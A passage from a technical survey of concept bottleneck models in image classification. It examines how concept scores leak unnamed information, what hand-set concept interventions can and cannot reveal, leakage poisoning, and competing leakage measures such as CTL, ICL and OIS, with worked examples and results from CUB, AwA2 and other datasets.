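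Failing to use the pixels that show a concept is a separate fault from leakage. If the score for a black tail is always 1 for birds with black tails and 0 for the rest, it contains no information beyond the true concept value, even if the encoder never uses the tail pixels. An encoder that uses only the tail pixels could still leak, for example by giving long black tails a higher score than short ones.

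Raman and colleagues measured the fault by masking either the part of the image that shows the concept, which should change the score, or a part that shows an unrelated concept, which should not. On CUB, masking the relevant part changed a plain model's scores by 0.113 on average and masking the irrelevant part changed them by 0.107, so the choice of part made almost no difference. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095.

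A black patch could disturb a network because it looks unlike anything in the training data, which might explain some of the effect of masking irrelevant parts. This less easily explains why covering the relevant part had so little effect. Filling the masks with an average colour instead of black also gave similar results.

Margeloiu and colleagues had earlier found signs of the same problem with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both independent and joint training, so a reward for predicting the label can't be the only cause. They caution that saliency methods may not be well suited to concept bottleneck models.

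Correlations between concepts are a more likely cause. If 95% of the birds in a dataset have tails the same colour as their bodies, an encoder that ignores tails can still get tail colour right 95% of the time. The majority vote in CUB makes this worse, because a photograph in which a branch hides the tail is still labelled with the species' usual tail colour. The encoder can only get that label right by using the rest of the bird.

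But the fault also occurs without such correlations. Raman and colleagues drew pictures with a triangle or a square in each of several positions, and chose each shape independently. All their encoders predicted the shapes perfectly. The researchers then kept one position fixed and searched for changes to the rest of the picture that would shift that position's score as much as possible. With seven-layer encoders, they could shift the score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With shallower encoders, the shift was smaller but still at least 0.4.

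Such changes produce pictures that a model would not normally receive. Among unaltered pictures with the same value for the concept, the scores varied much less, provided the encoder had trained on enough combinations of concepts. With half the possible combinations in the training data, the largest differences averaged 0.06 for the drawn shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. More varied training data therefore seems to help with unaltered pictures, but it does not ensure that the encoder uses the right pixels.

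## What changing a concept by hand can and cannot show

Changing a concept score by hand leaves the image the same, so it tests the label predictor, while masking part of a photograph tests the encoder. Developers often treat a good response to changed scores as evidence that a model decides from its concepts.

### The intervention curve

The standard test follows the protocol of Koh and colleagues. The experimenter replaces one concept score, or one group of related scores, with the true values for every test image, recomputes the decisions and records the accuracy. They then replace another, and so on until the label predictor receives only true values. Plotting the accuracy at each step gives an intervention curve. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports that a jointly trained model on CUB was 71.0% accurate without corrections, 80.4% after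 a fifth of the concept groups were corrected, 90.4% after two fifths and 98.0% after all of them.

The order of corrections changes the shape of the curve but not its last point. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* averages five random orders. Almudévar and colleagues also try correcting the least confident predictions first, which is closer to what a careful user would do. On AwA2, Laguna and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first than when they chose at random.

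Laguna and colleagues also reduce the curve to a single number, which they call intervenability:

E[ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ]

Here ŷ is the original decision, ŷ′ is the decision after the edit, and L measures how far each is from the true label. The number is positive if the edits help on average. The definition doesn't specify how to choose the concepts to edit, and the choice may depend on the true label, which a real user wouldn't know. Published values are therefore comparable only if the experimenters chose the concepts in the same way.

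Curves on CUB probably exaggerate how much a person could help. The "true" values are those typical of the species, so the corrections can include features hidden in the photograph, which an expert looking at it could not supply.

### Choosing the new value

A soft score can be replaced with 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. This doesn't work for a logit, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th and 5th percentiles. Espinosa Zarlenga uses +5 and −5, which correspond to soft scores of 0.993 and 0.007.

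Almudévar and colleagues object that converting a concept value into a score by inverting the sigmoid violates Bayes' rule, which requires

p(z | c) = p(c | z) · p(z) / p(c),

where z is the score and c is the true concept value. The left side describes how the scores vary among images with the same concept value. It depends on p(z), how common each score is overall, which the inverse sigmoid ignores. If the scores form two clusters, for example, most images with the concept will have scores spread around the upper cluster, and not at infinity. The percentiles avoid the infinity but still give every image the same value. In the minimal models of Almudévar and colleagues, the training targets of 3 and −3 are natural replacement values.

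Setting a concept to "present" by hand requires choosing a score. In practice this is a problem because the label predictor learned from scores that varied among images with the same concept value, and nothing determines which of those scores should stand for "present". Departing from the natural distribution is not a fault in itself, since an intervention overrides the score on purpose.

The percentiles are an especially doubtful choice for rare concepts. The rarest concepts kept for CUB are present in about 5% of the photographs. Even if the encoder scores every photograph with such a concept above every photograph without it, the 95th percentile falls at the boundary between the two groups. The value used for "present" would then be about the lowest score of any photograph that has the concept.

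### The intervention score

A fall in accuracy after correction could mean that the label predictor relied on leaked information, but a label predictor may also be too simple to compute the label from the concepts. To separate these explanations, Parisini and colleagues train a second label predictor of the same kind on true concept values and use its accuracy as the ceiling. Their intervention score is

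S = A_ceiling − A_corrected,

where A_corrected is the accuracy of the original model after replacing every score with its true value. The order of corrections makes no difference to S. For a successfully trained hard model, S is zero by construction, because its label predictor already learned from true values.

The score can separate models that look identical otherwise. Parisini and colleagues chose three pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy, on a toy table of numbers and two collections of artificial pictures:

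| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Toy table | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Shapes3D | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

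The last model's scores were all already right when rounded, so the "corrections" only moved scores such as 0.8 to 1 and 0.2 to 0. Yet its accuracy ended up 67 points below the ceiling. Its label predictor must have depended on differences between scores that a reader of the explanation would treat as the same.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor performance after interventions indicates leakage with "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity", so a model that performs poorly must have leakage, but one that performs well may have it too. They add that the test does not measure leakage at all in concept embedding models, where a model with more leakage can respond better to interventions.

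The claim of perfect specificity is slightly too strong. Suppose an encoder gives every image with a concept a score of 0.7 and every image without it 0.3, so nothing leaks. The label equals the concept, and the label predictor outputs 1 for any score between 0.5 and 0.9 and 0 otherwise. It is always right on the encoder's own scores. But if an intervention replaces 0.7 with 1, a value that never appeared in training, the predictor outputs 0. If half the images have the concept, accuracy falls to 50% and the intervention score is 0.5. Using the percentiles, 0.7 and 0.3, would have avoided this false positive. A large intervention score is still strong evidence of leakage, provided the new values resemble those in the label predictor's training data.

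### Corrections in the three-feature example

In the three-feature example, the true label is the majority value of a, b and u. The score for b is exact. When a is present, its score is 0.9 if u is 1 and 0.6 if u is 0. When a is absent, its score is 0.4 if u is 1 and 0.1 if u is 0. The 95th and 5th percentiles of the score for a are 0.9 and 0.1, so these are the values to write in.

Correcting b changes nothing. Correcting a changes two of the eight decisions:

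| a | b | u | True label | Score for a | Corrected score | Decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, a user who confirms that a is present turns a correct decision into a wrong one. The encoder produces 0.9 only when both a and u are 1, so writing in 0.9 has the same effect as changing u to 1. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

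Parisini and colleagues describe how this could happen in a clinic. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. None of the concepts covers this, but the model may learn to encode it in its concept scores. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly overwrite the information about spread.

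The intervention score misses this leak. The best possible accuracy from a and b is 75%, which is also the accuracy after correction, so the score is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The raw curve does show the leak, since it falls by 25 points. A simple identity explains the difference:

A_original − A_corrected = (A_original − A_ceiling) + (A_ceiling − A_corrected)

The left side is the fall in the raw curve. The first bracket is the excess accuracy that the ceiling test measures, and the second is the intervention score. In this example, the first bracket accounts for the whole fall.

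Real models can show the reverse. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the figures for plain, jointly trained models on reduced concept sets, and for a flexible network that received the true concept values, which can serve as an estimate of the ceiling:

| Task | Original | All corrected | Ceiling | Ceiling minus corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature example | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
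| AwA2, 9 concepts | 76.3% | 69.6% | 76.4% | 6.7 points |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 56.5% | 79.6% | 87.6% | 8.0 points |

On AwA2, the ceiling test detects no problem because the model doesn't exceed the ceiling, but its accuracy after correction is almost seven points too low. On CUB, correction raises accuracy by 23 points but still leaves it eight points below the ceiling. These gaps are upper estimates of the intervention score, because the models' own label predictors may be too simple to match the flexible network.

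Leakage can also go undetected by all of these tests at once. Keep the same scores, but let the true label be 1 only when a and b are both 1, and let the model's decision be 1 when the two scores add up to more than 1.3. The model is wrong only when a is 0 and b and u are both 1, where the scores add up to 1.4, so its accuracy is 87.5%. Correcting a replaces 0.4 with 0.1 and fixes the error, which raises accuracy to 100%, also the ceiling. The curve never falls and the intervention score is zero, although u was changing some of the model's decisions.

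*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* takes a steady rise in accuracy to demonstrate that its models use accurate concept information. The rise does show that the models respond correctly to true values, but as this example illustrates, it can't establish that their uncorrected decisions depend only on the named concepts.

Here too, the choice of replacement value matters, and it can give a user opposite answers about which concept matters. In the original three-feature task, after someone replaces the value of a with 0.9 or 0.1, the decision always equals a. If they use 0.6 or 0.4 instead, the decision always equals b, so changing a has no effect. The encoder produces all four values naturally, and accuracy is 75% either way.

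### Ordinary networks that respond to corrections

Laguna and colleagues showed that a network does not need a concept layer to respond to interventions. They start with an ordinary classifier whose training involved no concepts, and a small set of images with concept labels. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a probe, a small additional model that predicts the concepts from the activations z in one of the network's middle layers.
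2. To intervene, search for new activations z′ that the probe reads as the desired concept values c′ but that stay close to the original ones. This means minimising w · L_concept(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′), where q is the probe, d is the distance between the two sets of activations and w sets the balance.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get the new decision.

Supplying true concept values this way improved the predictions of ordinary classifiers on artificial data, on AwA2 and on CIFAR-10, where a vision-language model had labeled the concepts. It did not help on chest x-rays, where the task was to decide whether an x-ray showed any abnormal finding and the concepts were specific findings extracted from radiologists' reports.

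Laguna and colleagues then retrained the x-ray classifier's later layers to predict the correct label from edited activations. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so the activations for each x-ray stayed the same. The retrained classifier responded to corrections better than a concept bottleneck model did. Its AUC without corrections also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the concept bottleneck model.

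The improvement on AwA2 could occur whatever features these networks normally use. The concept values there identify the species, so moving the activations towards the right values also moves them towards the activations for the right species. The networks may still have learned the concepts on their own and been using them all along, and the unresponsive x-ray classifier suggests that the test can detect when a network relies little on the concepts.

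Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network to respond to concepts without training it to predict them. The task was CUB with 22 concepts. The network's second-to-last layer had 22 neurons reserved for interventions and 500 others. Training included the usual label loss and a second label loss, computed after overwriting the 22 neurons with the true concept values. No part of the loss compared the neurons' own outputs with the concepts. The trained network still became more accurate as the experimenter wrote in more true values.

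Without intervention, the 22 neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, compared with 93.9% for an independently trained concept bottleneck model. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the training gives each concept its own place in the network, because reusing the neuron that receives the true value is simpler than encoding the concept elsewhere. The neurons did learn something about the concepts, but at an AUC of 80.8%, a neuron's output is typically higher for a bird without the concept than for a bird with it about one time in five, so it would be a poor explanation. The other 500 neurons can also carry anything that helps predict the species.

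This network had learned how to use true concept values when someone supplies them. Its ordinary decisions, however, depend on the values its neurons take when nobody intervenes, and on the other 500 neurons. In mediation analysis terms, the concept score is the mediator, and overwriting it shows the effect of setting it to a chosen value. To find out how a change in the image affects the decision, we also need to know how that change affects the score and whether the change affects the decision in other ways.

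### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a model can respond well to corrections on ordinary images but poorly on images that differ from its training data. They studied designs that let information bypass the named concepts. One such design, a concept embedding model, uses the image to compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. A correction sets the probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the lists. But both lists come from the image, so the correction doesn't remove any extra information in the selected list.

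This is useful when the concepts are incomplete and the image is normal. If the image is unusual, the lists may contain values that the label predictor was never trained on, and correcting the concepts does not remove them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A plain concept bottleneck model with soft scores avoids it, because each correction replaces a score with a constant.

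They trained models on six tasks and corrupted the test images with "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels very light or very dark. They then corrected concepts in random order. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs on CUB with 22 concepts:

| Model | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
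| Hybrid, with extra unnamed scores | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

On clean images, the concept embedding model looks better than the plain one at every stage. On noisy images, correcting all the concepts raises the concept embedding model's accuracy by 38 points, compared with 74 points for the plain model. The concept embedding model ends at 44.6%, about half the 87.6% that a classifier could reach at best from the same 22 concept values without ever seeing the photographs.

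Comparing the two "all corrected" columns also tests for direct effects. The named concepts have the same true values in both columns, and only the noise differs. The concept embedding model's accuracy falls from 92.1% to 44.6%, so the noise must have changed its decision on at least 47% of the photographs without going through the corrected concepts. For the plain model, this direct effect is zero by design.

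The size of the problem varies by dataset. With all 112 CUB concepts corrected, noise lowered the concept embedding model's accuracy only from 98.8% to 96.1%. With all 85 AwA2 concepts corrected, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 44.8%, so a complete concept set does not reliably prevent leakage poisoning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found similar results with blurred, rescaled and distorted images.

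One proposed minimum standard for corrections is bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only those corrected values, even if the image is unusual. The concept embedding model meets this standard on clean CUB images but not on noisy ones.

MixCEM is designed to use extra information from the image only when it is likely to help. It represents each concept by a constant list of numbers plus a residual computed from the image, and multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty in bits of the predicted probability p. The residual keeps 92% of its strength at p = 0.99, 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain for noisy images, so the model relies more on the constants for those images. Training also switches off residuals at random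 and includes a loss for predicting the label from only the constants and the true concept values.

With all concepts corrected, MixCEM exceeded the ceiling even on noisy CUB images, which suggests that the residuals supplied some useful information. On AwA2 with nine concepts, its accuracy under noise after correction was 83.7%, compared with 35.5% for the concept embedding model and a ceiling of 76.4%. It fell short of the minimum standard on CIFAR-10, and briefly on CelebA, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to unreliable concept labels.

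MixCEM still depends on human corrections, without which it identified only 11.6% of the birds in noisy images. An expert can't supply those corrections if the noise also hides the concepts from them. The design also assumes that the model is uncertain about unusual images. If it is confident about a concept in an image unlike any it trained on, the residual stays at nearly full strength.

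## Scores that measure leakage

Corrections can succeed even when a model relies on leaked information. Several groups have therefore tried to measure leakage directly, by estimating what information a model's concept scores contain beyond the true concept values. Their measures differ mainly in whether this extra information is about the label, the other concepts, or unnamed features.

### Extra information about the label

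Parisini and colleagues compare how much a score reveals about the label with how much the true concept value reveals. For concept i, their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Dividing by the entropy of the label keeps the result between 0 and 1. A negative difference means that the score is less informative than the true value. This counts as poor concept learning, and the difference is set to zero. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

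In the three-feature example, the label has one bit of entropy, and a alone provides 0.19 bits of information about it. The score for a differs for each combination of a and u, so it reveals both. Half the time a and u agree, which determines the majority and therefore the label. Otherwise the label equals b, and its two values remain equally likely. The score therefore provides 0.5 bits, and the CTL for a is 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31. The score for b is exactly b, so its CTL is 0.

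Because CTL examines one score at a time, it can miss information that is spread over several. Suppose half the photographs with each label have a dark background. One score is slightly higher when the background is dark. Another is slightly higher when either the background is dark or the label is 1, but not both. Neither score alone provides any information about the label, but together they reveal it.

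Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together add about the label once all the true concept values are known. In the example, a and b leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label and the scores remove all of it, so the measure is 0.5 bits. This is larger than the CTL because u is more informative about the label when b is also known.

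*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the same formula but takes c to be the hard scores. Its method grows a decision tree from hard concept values, then checks whether soft scores can further split the groups at the ends of the branches. In the example, the tree produces four groups, one for each combination of a and b. When a and b agree, every case has the same label. When they differ, the soft score for a separates the labels perfectly, a gain of one bit. They differ in half of all cases, so the average gain is again 0.5 bits, and the tree also shows which cases are affected. However, the method tests soft scores only for concepts already used on the branch, so it can miss leakage through other concepts.

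If the true concept values determine the label, the scores cannot add anything once we condition on all of those values, so the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero for every model. This happens on CUB with the usual species-level concept values. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these values match the original annotations of individual photographs for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Given a photograph's original annotations, the best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. A model with 70% accuracy therefore has no leakage if the species-level values count as the truth, but probably has a lot if the original annotations do. The original annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is only a rough ceiling on accuracy without leakage.

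### Extra information about concepts and other features

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of Parisini and colleagues compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the two true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

In the example, ICL is 0, because the score for a depends only on a and u, which are unrelated to b.

Papers compute ICL differently. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both amounts of shared information by the entropies of the scores. Suppose two concepts have one bit of entropy each and share 0.2 bits, while their scores have two bits each and share 0.3. The original formula gives 0.15 − 0.2, which is negative and becomes 0, but the variant gives 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. Published values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

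Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, had earlier proposed two scores that use prediction accuracy instead of mutual information. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), they train small networks to predict the true value of each concept j from the model's score for each concept i, and record the AUC, πᵢⱼ. They repeat this with the true value of concept i as the input, which gives π*ᵢⱼ. With k concepts,

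OIS = (2/k) √( Σᵢⱼ (πᵢⱼ − π*ᵢⱼ)² ).

The OIS of the example is 0 because the score for a predicts a perfectly and predicts b no better than chance, just as a itself does. Neither ICL nor OIS can detect the leakage of u, because u is not a concept.

The niche impurity score (NIS) tests whether groups of other scores contain information about a concept. It sets aside the scores whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, then measures how well the rest predict the concept. It averages this over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is meant to indicate no impurity. The example has an NIS of about 0.54 because the score for a varies with u, not because the score for b reveals anything about a. This variation limits the correlation between a and its score to 0.86. At thresholds above 0.86, the score for a is no longer set aside, so it counts as an impurity in its own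 concept. Ordinary random noise in the score would have the same effect.

Almudévar and colleagues measure information about features outside the concept list. For such a feature n, their uncertainty reduction ratio is

[H(n | c) − H(n | c, z)] / H(n),

where z is the model's internal representation of the concepts. In the example, z is simply the two scores, which reveal u completely, so the ratio is 100%. Computing the ratio requires labels for the unnamed features. These exist for artificial pictures, but on a real task a developer who had them could simply add the features to the concept list.

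### Validation against interventions

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores, CTL and ICL, against the intervention score, which is the gap between the ceiling and a model's accuracy after full correction. With either score, they could identify the leakier model in each of three matched pairs. The models in each pair had nearly equal accuracy, but their intervention scores differed by up to 0.67. CTL and ICL were close to zero for models with hard scores.

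They then trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets, using soft scores or logits and a range of values for λ, the weight on concept errors. The table shows how strongly each leakage measure correlated with the intervention score.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Toy table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
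| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The correlations between CTL and the intervention score range from 0.49 to 0.84. Squaring them shows that CTL accounts for between 24% and 71% of the variance in the intervention score.

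CTL may still be right in those cases, because the intervention score is only a proxy for leakage. In the three-feature example, the intervention score is zero, but CTL correctly detects that the score for *a* contains extra information. Even a perfect measure of leakage would therefore not correlate perfectly with the intervention score.

The correlations may also make CTL look better than it is. The models on each dataset differed mainly in λ and in whether they used soft scores or logits. A low λ increases leakage and makes models respond worse to corrections, so CTL and the intervention score would rise together even if CTL could not distinguish two models with the same λ. This is like a correlation between two surrogates across patients in medicine. Regulators would also want to know whether a treatment that changes one surrogate changes the clinical outcome.

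Makonnen and colleagues came closer to such an experiment. They constructed artificial concept scores and controlled how much extra information they contained. When they reduced that information, their estimate of leakage fell in nearly every setting. This shows that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that the estimated number of bits is correct.

### The dispute over the oracle impurity score

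Parisini and colleagues consider OIS unreliable. Models with hard scores, which they regard as free of leakage, had OIS values well above zero and about as high as those of some models with a lot of leakage. OIS also varied too much between repeated evaluations of the same model to tell apart the models in their matched pairs. NIS did worse, and tended to be lower for the models with more leakage.

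Almudévar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, recommending OIS as a practical substitute for the uncertainty reduction ratio because it needs only concept labels. They ranked models by both measures, and the rank correlations were between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also uses OIS and NIS as evidence that its training method reduces leakage.

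The formula for OIS explains much of the disagreement. It squares the differences between AUCs, so a score counts as impure whether it predicts a concept better or worse than the true value does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to count missing information as well as extra information. But it means that a hard model with ordinary concept errors has a positive OIS even if nothing leaks.

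Squaring also prevents random errors from cancelling out. If each estimated difference is off by 0.05 in a random direction, a model with no impurity gets an OIS of about 0.1, however many concepts it has. An error of this size can hide the difference between two similar models, but it matters less when the models are very different. Almudévar and colleagues ranked models that included three versions of their own design, which removes much of the extra information, so the differences were large. OIS therefore seems usable for ranking very different designs, but not for deciding whether a particular model leaks.

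Parisini and colleagues' results are also less one-sided than their conclusion. CTL beat OIS on all eight datasets, but OIS beat ICL on three.

Raman and colleagues found that OIS and NIS indicated no impurity in their shape encoders, although changes elsewhere in the picture could shift the encoders' predictions. Both measures compare concept predictions with true values on ordinary pictures, where these encoders are accurate. Neither these measures nor CTL and ICL test which part of the picture a prediction depends on.

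### Estimating information in continuous scores

Every measure is easy to compute for the three-feature example because each score has at most four values. Real scores are usually continuous, which causes several problems.

Mutual information does not depend on how far apart the scores are. If the score for a were 0.9000 and 0.8999 instead of 0.9 and 0.6 when a is present, its exact CTL would still be 0.31. Whether an estimate would detect this difference depends on the method and the amount of data. ICL divides by the entropy of the scores. A continuous score generally has infinite entropy, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits, so the value of ICL depends on how one estimates the entropy.

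Parisini and colleagues estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points. The error in this estimate grows with the number of dimensions, so the error for a list of 16 numbers in a concept embedding model would not cancel the error for a single true value. They therefore could not compute CTL for these lists, and instead reported the total information that each list contains about the label. This total would be positive even for a list with no leakage, just as *a* itself provides 0.19 bits in the example, so it is useful only for comparing similar models.

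Leakage scores also depend on where in the model leakage is measured. As λ increased in concept embedding models, leakage in the concept probabilities fell, much as it did in plain concept bottleneck models. But the embeddings, which the label predictor uses, contained more and more information about other concepts. A developer who measured only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that leakage had fallen.

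Makonnen and colleagues avoid distances by training two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concept values and one that also receives the scores. The difference between their average losses is the estimated leakage. If the first classifier is too simple, the estimate is too high, just as the ceiling test can indicate leakage where there is none. If the second classifier overfits, the estimate is too low and can even be negative, which happened in a few of their experiments. Boosted decision trees were the most stable of the three kinds of classifier they tried.

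### Almost no leakage, but no use of the concepts

*Measuring What Matters* provides two synthetic benchmarks with a known rule connecting the concepts to the label. One is the robot classification task described earlier. The other uses Sudoku boards, with one concept for each row, column and block. A board is valid if all 27 concepts are true.

The researchers measured leakage in four kinds of model trained on the robots. The energy-based model encodes the image once and uses this encoding to detect the concepts and to predict the label. It predicts the label from the concepts only after someone has corrected a concept. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a random vector.

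The researchers also rounded each model's concept outputs to 0 or 1. This changes none of the stated concepts, so a model that decides only from them should be unaffected. The last column shows how accuracy changed on the robots for which they did this.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change after inserting own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
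| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

CTL and ICL are lowest for the energy-based model, although its initial decision does not come from its concepts. Its accuracy fell by 6 points when the researchers inserted its own answers, and by 44.5 points when the concept labels in the training data came from a vision-language model. The plain model's CTL was about 30 times as high, but its accuracy did not change. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts a direct path from the image to the decision as leakage, but CTL and ICL do not detect it because they measure only the concept predictions. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences may not be meaningful, but the reason for the energy-based model's low score does not depend on the run.

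The same architecture gets a very different result on the uncertainty reduction ratio. On Shapes3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that the energy-based model removed 47.1% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, compared with 18.1% for a plain concept bottleneck model and 45.5% for an ordinary network. The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks and the ratio measures the internal representation instead of the concept predictions. The ratio is not always high for energy-based models. On MPI3D it was 25.2%, slightly below the plain model's 28.1%.

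The ratio does not reliably indicate whether a model uses the extra information. The task on Shapes3D is to name an object's shape, and the named concepts allow an accuracy of only about 30%:

| Model | Uncertainty reduction ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, hard scores | 18.4% | 29.7% |
| Plain concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| Energy-based | 47.1% | 100.0% |

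The first two models have almost the same ratio, but only the plain one exceeds the ceiling. The autoregressive model rounds its scores after the ratio is measured, so the extra information does not reach its label predictor. The minimal model contains very little information about the colours but still identifies every shape, perhaps because its scores encode the shape directly. The ratio would not detect this because it covers only unnamed features, and shape is the label.

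### Information present and information used

None of these measures can show that a model uses its concepts, because none of their formulas includes the model's decision ŷ. They compare the model's concept scores with the true concepts, the true label or other features of the image. If those scores stayed the same, replacing the label predictor, even with one that always gives the same answer, would not change any of the measures.

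The three-feature example shows errors in both directions. The last column of the table gives H(ŷ | c), the uncertainty about the model's decision that remains after learning a and b. It is zero exactly when concept capture holds.

| Version | CTL for a | Conditional measure | Ratio for u | H(ŷ given c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.5 bits | 100% | 0.5 bits |
| Model decides 1 only if both scores round to 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
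| True label is 1 only if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 100% | 0.5 bits |

In the second version, all three measures indicate leakage, but the model does not use the leaked information. In the third, the original model still uses u, but CTL and the conditional measure are zero because u no longer provides information about the true label.

Trained models can also contain information that they barely use. For the test robots with new foot shapes, a classifier given the concept embedding model's internal lists could tell with over 99% accuracy whether the feet were pointy or flat. This information would have helped classify the robots, but the model's label predictor barely used it.

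Saralajew and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses its concepts by trying to reconstruct its decisions from its concept scores. The reconstruction failed for concept embedding models on CUB because the missing information was in their internal lists. The same test should reveal when an energy-based model bypasses its concepts. But a successful reconstruction would not show that the named concepts account for the decisions, since the scores may leak. In the three-feature example, reconstruction would succeed because the scores determine every decision.

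A classifier could identify the species from the concept scores alone 72% of the time when the encoder processed the whole photograph. When each score could depend only on a small patch, accuracy fell to 43%, close to the 37.5% possible from the original annotations. Much of the extra information in the scores therefore came from using more than a single patch.

One could estimate H(ŷ | c) for a real model by training a classifier to predict the model's decisions from the true concept values. The encoder's mistakes would also affect the estimate, so it would be best to use only images where every rounded score is correct. With 112 concepts, there may be few such images.

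## Declared side channels and the dispute over harmless leakage

The leakage described so far was hidden inside concept scores. Developers can also supply extra information openly, through a declared side channel that runs from the image to the label predictor and bypasses the named concepts. They usually do this to make up for an incomplete concept set.

### Designs with a side channel

The simplest design is the hybrid model, which places unnamed units next to the concept scores. The decision is

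ŷ = f(ĉ, z),

where z is a list of numbers that the encoder computes from the image. Training pushes each score in ĉ towards its concept but leaves z free to hold anything that helps predict the label.

A post-hoc residual model starts from an existing network and adds the outputs of two predictors, one using the concept scores and the other using the network's internal features. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats both designs, along with concept embedding models, as versions of one general model. The side channel in concept embedding models is harder to notice because each list of numbers is labeled with a concept's name.

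In another design, the concept memory reasoner, the side channel picks one rule from a learned list and the model applies that rule to the concepts. This would suit the three-feature example, where the label is "a and b" if u is 0 and "a or b" if u is 1. A user could read the rule the model picked, but the choice would depend on u, which is not a named concept.

Correcting a concept in a hybrid model leaves z as it was. If the encoder mistook a black wing for a brown one, z may still contain information that fits a brown wing. In October 2026, Marcou and colleagues proposed residual stochastic models, which update the unnamed units as well. These models treat the logits of the concepts and of the unnamed units as draws from a joint normal distribution that depends on the image. When someone corrects all the concepts, the average of the unnamed logits moves to

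μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c* − μ_c).

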